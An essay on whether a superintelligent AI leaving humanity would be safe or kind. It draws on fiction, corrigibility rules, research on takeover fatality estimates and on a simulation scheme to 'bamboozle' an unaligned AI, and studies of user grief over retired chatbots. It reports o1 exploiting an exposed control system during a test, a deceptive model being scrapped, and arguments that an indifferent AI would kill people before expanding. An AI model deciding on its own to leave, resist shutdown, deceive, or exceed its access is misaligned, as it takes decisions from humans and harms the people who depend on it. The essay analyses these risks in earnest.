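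Corrigibility in this sense makes a machine easy to switch off, but it doesn't entitle the machine to leave. After people switch off a corrigible machine, they can repair it, redirect it, or turn it on again if they regret the decision. People lose all those options when a machine goes to another universe, or stops running on matter as Samantha does.

AI companies have begun to write rules that bear on this. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, during the present stage of AI development, not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct it, including by shutting it down. Claude can disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't resist by deceiving people, sabotaging work or trying to escape. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, tells them not to take on goals nobody has given them, such as keeping themselves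 running, and to stay within the scope of autonomy agreed with the people they work for.

Both sets of rules would seem to forbid a superintelligence from leaving people for their own good, though neither mentions the case. An AI that refuses one task leaves the user free to do it another way or find somebody else, but an AI that chooses on its own to stop responding everywhere at once takes a decision away from humans. By 2026, laboratories were treating it as a safety failure when an agent acted outside its authorized scope. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

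A machine that followed such rules and accepted the autonomy argument could still tell people that it thought they would be better off without it, explain why, and help them prepare. It would then have to wait for their decision. If they dismissed it, the result might look just like a departure ending, with the machine gone and people running their own affairs, except that they would have chosen it. If they kept it, it would go on helping them, perhaps with an occasional reminder that they could do more for themselves.

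The drawback of this arrangement is that people may never agree to the machine leaving, even if it is right that they need it to. They would then stay comfortable but keep declining. But if it leaves whenever it judges that best, their safety depends on its never being wrong about what is good for them. At present, nobody can check a superintelligence's judgement well enough to justify depending on it in this way.

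### Ending a conversation

AI systems already leave people in one small way. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The models were to use it only when a user asked them to, or in rare and extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. Anthropic said it did this mainly for the models' possible welfare. It didn't claim to know whether they have welfare, but in tests it had seen a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content.

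In motive, Claude's ability to end a conversation is more like Samantha's exit than that of Campbell's Machine, since Anthropic was not trying to teach users independence. But unlike Samantha, Claude can leave because the company decided it could, and only under conditions the company set. Anthropic also told Claude not to leave if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, so the people who most need an answer should still get one. Claude's exit isn't final either. The user can't send any more messages in that conversation, but they can edit an earlier one or open a new chat straight away.

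## Would people on Earth be safe after an AI left?

Samantha stops running on matter, Banks's civilizations pass into hidden dimensions, and McDonald's aeais escape to another universe. By sending the machines to another plane, the writer gives them unlimited room that nobody else was using, so they can grow as much as they like and Theodore and Amy can still watch the sunrise.

Nobody knows how to run a computer without matter and energy, so a real AI that left Earth would probably still be in the same universe as the people it left. The nearest large source of energy is the Sun, which people need too. An aligned AI would take that need into account, so the harder case is an indifferent AI.

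In a question session published as *Transcript*, Ryan Sean Adams, a host of the podcast Bankless, asked Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't "just blast off of the Earth" and go somewhere more interesting. Yudkowsky said it could if it wanted to, but that it could start colonizing the universe slightly earlier if it used up the easily available energy on Earth's surface as it left.

### Why not use both?

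In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, makes the same argument at more length. He says an AI could mine asteroids and burn Earth's forests too, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He is responding to people who often tell him that an AI would mine asteroids instead, because Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe.

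Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. The extra energy early on would let the AI send out its probes sooner. Those probes could then reach some galaxies that later ones could not, because the universe is expanding.

This makes the living world valuable as fuel only at the start. By Soares's figure, burning everything alive would yield about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth in ten days. The Sun puts out that much in less than a thousandth of a second. Once the AI had large solar collectors in space, burning life would add almost nothing to its energy supply.

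But the AI could kill everyone without touching the forests. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would freeze. It might also ruin the planet before it left, by building factories and launch sites as fast as possible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's case in the comments, thinks this industrial damage is a more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight.

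### Asking a billionaire for $77

The Sun shines in every direction, so at Earth's distance its light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is about 150 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius, about 6,370 kilometres. Earth's share of the light is therefore:

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = 6,370² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has built a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that catches all of a star's light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell and give up Earth's share of the light. Yudkowsky compares asking the AI for this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of about $170 billion, for the same share of his money, about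 $77.

Arnault could easily afford to give away $77, but he has no reason to. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will make slightly fewer of them for every bit of sunlight it gives up. The loss is tiny, but the AI gets nothing in return. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend it on.

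Yudkowsky also calculates how little energy people need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system. The size of the solar system therefore does little to protect people, whose safety depends almost entirely on what the AI wants.

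Several commenters on the essay think Arnault is a bad example. He has given large sums to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. He also has to refuse most requests, because giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare sunlight for. And people would be asking to keep something they already have, which most of us find harder to refuse than a request for a gift. These are good objections to the choice of Arnault, but they all depend on him having some concern for other people, and the analogy is meant to describe an AI that has none.

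The argument also depends on the AI wanting as much energy as it can get. An AI content with a few power stations wouldn't build a shell around the Sun. Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies will produce such an easygoing machine, because they train their systems to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. He gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that somebody had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the text.

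This shows persistence but not a desire for unlimited resources, since o1 was trying to get one piece of text. Yudkowsky also argues that modest aims might not limit what an AI does. A lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get something done is to build a servant that isn't lazy. An AI could also have a hundred goals, most of them easy to satisfy, and still want the whole Sun because of one that isn't. These arguments make it unsafe to assume that an AI will be modest, but they don't prove that none could be.

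### How little concern would be enough?

If an AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, it would need to care about people only very slightly to do so. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He puts a trillionth of humanity's income at about $100 a year, and people already spend more than that on all sorts of causes, including protecting nature and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks an AI's preferences will probably be as messy as ours, and that there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilization that made it.

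Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a little concern from an AI could be enough, but they doubt that people will get even that. Yudkowsky told Bankless that making an AI care slightly is "the same problem" as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time still needs all of Windows 11. Soares thinks making an AI care slightly is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

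The comparison with Windows works for concern aimed at exactly the right thing, which may be as hard to build in a small amount as in a large one. But Christiano argues that rough concern might arise without anyone building it, as people's concern for whales did. Rough concern may not protect what people want it to protect, however. Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a bit like humans, but he expects it to replace humans with an improved version. Similarly, people who love nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and some of the animals would not survive the changes.

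In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how much an AI would lose by sparing people. He thinks the main loss would come from delay, because the AI would have to expand more carefully, rather than from the energy people use. He guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month and would reduce what the AI could eventually obtain by well under a billionth.

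Keeping Earth as it is would take more of an AI's resources than any other way of sparing people. Destroying the oceans and keeping everyone in a shelter would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software would take less still, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. So an AI that devoted very little to human welfare might keep people alive without leaving them a planet. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point about an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival. A dollar is plenty while air and food are readily available, but it won't buy a place in a space habitat after other machines have taken Earth apart.

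Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have some small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough. For example, the AI might be in a great hurry, or it might be racing against other AIs and unable to afford a month's delay. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of roughly 70% that a small motive exists and works. After adding the other dangers, including deaths while the AIs are seizing power, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. If people avoid extinction, he expects about 35% of them to die, so the expected share of deaths is:

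0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

These figures are very rough guesses, and they apply to a world where misaligned AIs have already taken nearly all power, not one where an AI leaves. One reader of the notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than let industry kill them by accident.

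### Bees, cookies and simulations

Some replies don't depend on the AI caring about people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that people could wipe out bees if they thought it worth the effort. Instead, they protect bees purely out of self-interest, because bees pollinate crops. An AI might likewise keep people around if they were useful to it.

Comparative advantage is a well-known result in economics that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that make hotdogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's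 hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

But the result assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Sylvania's workers make 45 hotdogs in 45 hours, while Freedonia's workers could make 75 in the same time if they took over Sylvania's kitchens. Freedonia could then keep all 75, which is much better than saving an hour by trading. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky compares hoping to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to hoping Arnault will pay $77 for a cookie when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

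Bees are safe because people can't yet make a cheaper pollinator. But an AI able to build a shell around the Sun could presumably make a cheaper replacement for almost anything people do.

The AI might still spare people out of caution about other powerful minds. For instance, it might expect to meet aliens who would pay for a living human civilization or distrust a machine that had killed its makers. Soares accepts that an AI might store human brains as data and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't find this very comforting. Few people who ask him whether an AI would leave them alone have this outcome in mind.

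David Matolcsi worked out the most detailed version of this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He imagines that a civilization like ours builds an aligned superintelligence and comes to control a large part of the universe. He wants that civilization to run many realistic simulations of worlds on the verge of building AI. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the civilization rewards it with ten real planets if it leaves people free on their planet, prevents them from building dangerous rivals and permanently commits itself never to harm them. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on.

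An AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that it is in a simulation, sparing people pays when:

10*p* > 1 − *p*

That is true whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI must also commit before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, because otherwise it could wait, check, and then do as it liked.

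Soares objects that our fate may already be nearly settled, in which case worlds that started out like ours and succeeded would be far too rare to offer enough planets to save the ones that failed. Matolcsi answers that one could count worlds that were like ours two hundred years ago, when less was settled. Soares also suspects that a successful civilization would rather use its planets for something else. Matolcsi says he would give some up for this purpose. The AI in his scheme doesn't need to care about people, but somebody very powerful in another world has to.

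### Space will be theirs

Two researchers have predicted that advanced machines will live mostly in space. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1992 speech *Pigs in Cyberspace* that machines are better suited than human bodies to exploring the universe, and that "space will be theirs." Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2017 talk quoted in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) that AIs would realize that most resources are "not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space." Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that he expects trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050.

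Their reason for expecting machines to leave doesn't depend on kindness, but neither forecast leaves Earth clearly safe. In the same speech, Moravec predicted that less and less of the machines' territory would be undeveloped frontier, so they would compete by making better use of matter they already had. *Superhumanism*, Platt's (1995) profile of Moravec for Wired, describes a machine civilization that expands into space and eventually subsumes Earth. In an extract from the profile, included in a collection of predictions at Elon University, Moravec imagines a bankrupt company leaving its robots running unsupervised in space. They become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and a serious problem for the comfortable humans at home. Moravec thought all this was desirable as well as inevitable, so he had no need to argue that people would be safe.

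Schmidhuber is more reassuring about people. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he argued that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He said people are cleverer than ants but don't kill them all, and a huge number are still around.

A builder who isn't interested in ants will pour concrete over a nest on his site, but ants do well as a group because they have nests almost everywhere. People live only on Earth, and by Schmidhuber's own forecast, AIs will be building nearby. He said in his talk that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light while the rest escapes, and added, "It's not going to stay like that." If he means that the AIs will catch the rest, they will need to leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, and an AI that isn't interested in people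 has no obvious reason to do so.

### The next superintelligence

Even if an AI leaves without doing any damage, the people it leaves behind still know how to build another, or at least know that it can be done. In *Her*, nothing seems to stop Elements Software from selling a new operating system the following week.

Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers don't pay for an assistant that leaves, so OpenAI would change the design until it got one that stayed. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would carry on.

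Suppose, for illustration, that each new superintelligence has an 80% chance of leaving quietly, a 10% chance of staying to help and a 10% chance of destroying everyone. If people build another whenever one leaves, they will eventually get either a helper or a destroyer. The two are equally likely, so a 10% risk on the first attempt becomes a 50% risk in the long run. People might learn enough from each attempt to improve the odds, but they wouldn't learn much from a machine that left without explanation.

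People on Earth might not have to wait long for the next attempt, because the leading AI developers were very close together in 2026. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, the testing company Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of its table on 7 September, with 53 points each. If either model had disappeared that day, another with the same score would still have been in use. Fifteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 58 on Artificial Analysis's page about the model.

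Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. Xiaomi claims 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Once people have copies of such a model, its maker can't take them back, and a departing AI could do so only by breaking into a great many computers.

None of these models is a superintelligence, and a machine that had spent a year improving itself might be much further ahead of its rivals than Claude is of MiMo. But the rivals would only have to reach the point where it began improving itself, not the point it had reached when it left. Its makers could get there sooner by repeating their earlier work, if they still had their records and computers. Human self-government could then last months rather than centuries.

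Soares thinks an indifferent AI would foresee that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with it. He argues that taking people apart for materials would be easier than defending everything against whatever they built next, or than closely watching them while they tried to avoid being watched. An AI that planned to use the Sun would therefore have a reason to kill people before it left, even if it had no use for their atoms.

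Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources, and that this would take little compared with feeding the humans. He is probably right about the amount. But an AI with no concern for people would still compare that amount with the resources needed to kill them, and it would have to maintain the police for as long as people existed. Shulman's reply therefore works best for an AI that cares slightly about people or has some other reason to keep them alive, such as Matolcsi's simulations. An AI that policed people this closely would also not really have left.

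A machine that really could escape to another plane of existence would have much less to fear from a rival on Earth, so it would not need to kill or police people. It would also have no selfish reason to protect them from the rival.

An aligned AI would care what happened to people on Earth, so the rebuilding problem gives it a reason not to simply leave. Campbell's Machine left people helpless against invaders from another planet, but a modern machine would leave them with laboratories that could build a hostile AI. It could stay and guard against this itself, or leave behind something like Tegmark's gatekeeper. Matolcsi asks for roughly the same thing from the AIs in his simulations, which must keep people from wiping themselves out with new technology while interfering as little as possible.

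A friendly superintelligence could also help people govern the technology before it leaves. Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere, including at companies that would otherwise keep building it. The superintelligence could work out how inspectors might detect secret training runs and show governments what they were risking. People would then be enforcing a rule they had made themselves, which suits the purpose of the departure better than relying on a hidden guardian.

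The treaty would be easier to break than a gatekeeper, though. Governments change, computers get cheaper, and people who remember an AI that cured diseases will want another one. Before leaving for good, an aligned AI would need to see the treaty work for some time, perhaps until the people enforcing it had never dealt with the AI.

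## What happens to people who relied on the AI?

Even if a treaty held and nobody built another superintelligence, the people who had relied on the first one would have to manage without it. Stories that end with the AI leaving seldom show how they manage. *Her* stops the morning after, with Theodore and Amy on the roof, and Asimov's Machines disappear between two stories. Campbell follows the people his Machine abandons, but he is more interested in raiders and aliens than in who looks after the sick.

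A superintelligence that ran the hospitals, power stations and food supply would leave that work undone when it left. Some of the people who used to do the work would be dead or out of practice, and their children might never have learned it. Many people would also miss the AI itself, even if others kept those services running.

### Robots that promised to check in

Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* is set centuries after its robots left. According to the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association's summary, *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2022), the robots of Panga became self-aware, laid down their tools and walked into the wilderness. They are a legend by the time one of them, Mosscap, arrives to honour an old promise to check in. It meets Dex, a tea monk, and can't go home until it has found out what people need.

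The robots left under an agreement that Strange Horizons describes as the Parting Promise. They may come back whenever and however they like, but people may not contact them first. Dex's society gave up the robots' labour but kept its technology, and it seems to be doing well. In an extract from the sequel on the site of its publisher, Macmillan, Dex has a pocket computer with a satellite signal, burns biogas and writes to village councils.

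But Chambers also skips the hardest part, the first years after the robots left, when people had to take over their work. By the time Mosscap asks what people need, everyone who struggled through those years is long dead. Under the Promise, they couldn't have called the robots for help either, whereas Russell's machines would at least come back if an asteroid threatened. Chambers's robots aren't superintelligent and left to live their own lives, so perhaps they owed nobody a handover. But an AI that left for people's sake would have to ask them what they needed before leaving.

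### Goodbye to Soulmate

No superintelligence has ever left, so the closest evidence comes from AI products that companies have shut down or changed. The companies made those decisions, not the AI, and none of the products ran essential services such as hospitals. Users could also switch to a rival app the same day, whereas in *Her* every system leaves at once. A real departure could therefore cause far worse practical disruption than these cases did, so they are more useful as evidence about attachment.

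Soulmate, an app that gave each user an AI companion, shut down in 2023. Users realized a few days beforehand that it was in trouble, according to Scientific American. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, noticed them discussing it online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), she analysed written answers from 58 users, collected in the days before and after the shutdown. Most experienced the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Users often worked out with their companion what to do, and most saved its personality to recreate it on another platform.

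Futurism describes two users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. When Mike Hepp learned of the shutdown, he asked his companion, Sam, a series of questions and used them to build an imitation on another app. A user called Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should copy him too. The chatbot told her not to, so she made up a mourning ritual and held it the day before the app closed. Hanson thought Samantha could have left a copy behind, but Jollimore doubted that Theodore would accept one. Soulmate's users were similarly divided, as those who thought their companion could be moved tried to move it, while those who thought it existed only in that app grieved.

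Jaime Banks surveyed 58 volunteers who had used Soulmate. According to Syracuse University, a few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. A survey of 58 volunteers in the first few days can't establish how many of Soulmate's users felt bereaved or for how long. Banks worries that people in this position may grieve without support because nobody around them recognizes the loss. If a superintelligence left, everybody would recognize the loss, but the friends who might have helped would often be grieving too.

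### When a companion turns cold

Replika's AI companions remained available in 2023, but their behavior changed. That February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic roleplay for everyone, and companions that used to flirt began answering, "let's change the subject." In late March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

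In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer than their relationship with a close friend but less close than with a family member. Another 120 rated how much they would mourn losing various things forever, on a scale up to 100. Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, where its most devoted users are likely to be.

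They then used software to classify the mood of 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. People were posting four times as much overall, so the share of posts that were negative is a better guide. It rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning mental health problems went from 4 to 63, still under 1% of posts. The software wasn't very precise. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

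An experiment gave firmer evidence of cause. In it, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their companion. They expected to mourn the original at about 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold and lost interest in them, and 39 if it turned cold but the company let them go back to the old version. The option to go back therefore reduced the expected mourning by only about a quarter.

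Another experiment took its scenario from *Her*. Some of the 302 participants imagined that their companion now understood language better, and others that it could now talk to over 8,000 other users and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Expected mourning was 21 in the first group and 40 in the second, compared with 14 when nothing changed. Both groups agreed that the AI had become more capable. These answers suggest that Theodore's reaction to Samantha's 641 other loves is common, though people may be poor at predicting their own grief.

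The Replika results also matter for an AI that stays but does less. If it becomes distant as it cuts back, people may feel they have lost it even though it is still there. It would do better to hand over tasks while staying as friendly as before.

### GPT-4o leaves twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts.

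On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. If the figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could must have been higher.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts about the first removal of GPT-4o, made by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow. People also objected to how OpenAI removed the model. Of the posts that complained about losing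 a choice, 28% discussed users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers both removals, using 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 that were sorted into categories by GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only about 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

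Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, although this time users had two weeks' notice. The notice may have given them time to organize, or they may have realized that OpenAI wouldn't change its mind again. Either way, a count of posts is a poor measure of distress. The hashtag also leaves out anyone happy with GPT-5, so neither study can show how most users felt.

Attachment like this can also be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model good at emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. A corrigible AI doesn't resist being switched off, but someone still has to be willing to switch it off. If people voted on whether to dismiss a superintelligence, many of them would see it as a friend they could lose.

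### Is it really gone?

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending a relationship with an AI is sometimes essential and isn't harmful in itself, but that it does harm when a company cuts people off without helping them through the change or letting them end things on their own terms. According to a forum summary of the paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, people who ended the relationship themselves generally found more closure. Those who weren't sure the companion was gone for good could spend a long time trying to get it back, a state the researchers call "ambiguous loss".

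By this standard, most departure endings treat people badly. Mannie doesn't know what became of Mike, and Popp is still puzzling over Golem many years later. Samantha at least says goodbye, but she tells Theodore to find her if he ever gets to where she is going, which could keep a lonely man hoping for years. Campbell's Machine is harsh, but it says it is leaving and explains why.

### Fractions without help

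Researchers can test the effect on skills directly by giving people an AI and then taking it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did this with fractions. In the first experiment, everyone worked through 12 problems, and a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of them, while the others solved 74%. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

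A flaw in the design may have exaggerated the gap. The first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available and kept 585 people. The gap was much smaller, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

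The harm was mainly to the 61% of AI users who said they had used it to get answers, who solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the answer-seekers may have been more inclined to give up from the start, though the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

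*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Once help was no longer available, people who had asked the AI for help got 3.42 items right a minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 for people who hadn't. Here too, people chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

These results give limited support to the dependence argument's claim that constant help weakens people's ability or will to act. Working on fractions with an AI for a quarter of an hour is very different from having everything done for you for a lifetime. The participants mostly missed a chance to practise, and nobody lost a skill they had used for years. The argument depends equally on people recovering after the AI leaves, and problems set straight after it disappears can't show whether they would.

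The same results are also a reason not to withdraw the AI suddenly. People did better while they had the AI, and their performance dropped only once it was gone, much as someone who can't do long division is in trouble mainly when the calculator breaks. An AI that planned to leave would therefore have more reason to worry about people's lost skills than one that planned to stay, and it could begin by changing how it helped. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice left high school students worse at working alone. A version that guided the students through the work reduced the harm.

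### Notice periods and saved copies

AI companies now make some promises about how they retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, promises customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users about two weeks' notice in 2026 and said it would always be clear about "what's changing and when". OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives organizations more leeway than individuals, letting them keep certain older models for a limited period while they adapt.

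A company can also keep a model available without keeping the version its users valued. After February 2026, GPT-4o remained available to developers building software on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu points out that the latest fixed version on offer dates from November 2024. ChatGPT's users had spent most of 2025 talking to later versions.

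In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. A retired model could therefore return, which few departure endings allow, but Anthropic doesn't promise anyone access to it. The company says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number it offers.

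Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 by keeping it available after retiring it on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model and developers can apply for access. Kurzweil wanted something like this from Samantha in *Her*. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for its other models.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but doesn't commit to acting on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for people who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic responded by publishing a page of advice for users changing models, which Theodore never had. The company accepts that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers, so the request is weak evidence that the model cares about anyone.

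Keeping the weights also carries risks. *On model weight preservation* objects that if Anthropic ever had to shut down a sufficiently dangerous model, saving a copy could be reckless, because outsiders might steal it or an AI might smuggle it out. A copy of a friendly AI would be a useful backup, but people may not know whether theirs was friendly.

### Fifteen years' notice

Sixty days may be enough to move software to a new model, but it isn't enough to train a surgeon. Suppose a country needs 10,000 surgeons, but an AI has been doing nearly all the operations and only 500 people still know how to operate. If each surgeon can train two others every five years and nobody retires, the number triples every five years, from 500 to 1,500, 4,500 and then 13,500, so the country has enough surgeons after about fifteen years.

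If the AI leaves overnight, people can do only 5% of the needed operations at first, 15% after five years and 45% after ten. These figures are optimistic, because surgeons with twenty times as many patients as they can treat would have little time to teach. If the AI announces its departure fifteen years ahead and does the operations people can't yet do in the meantime, everyone who needs surgery can still have it.

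A gradual handover has its own drawback, since trainees have to practise on real patients. For years, beginners would operate on people even though the AI was a better surgeon, and some patients might die as a result. Hospitals already accept a milder version of this when junior doctors operate under supervision. The AI could supervise in the same way, taking over only when a trainee was about to make a serious mistake. It could also ask patients to volunteer, but most would probably choose the AI.
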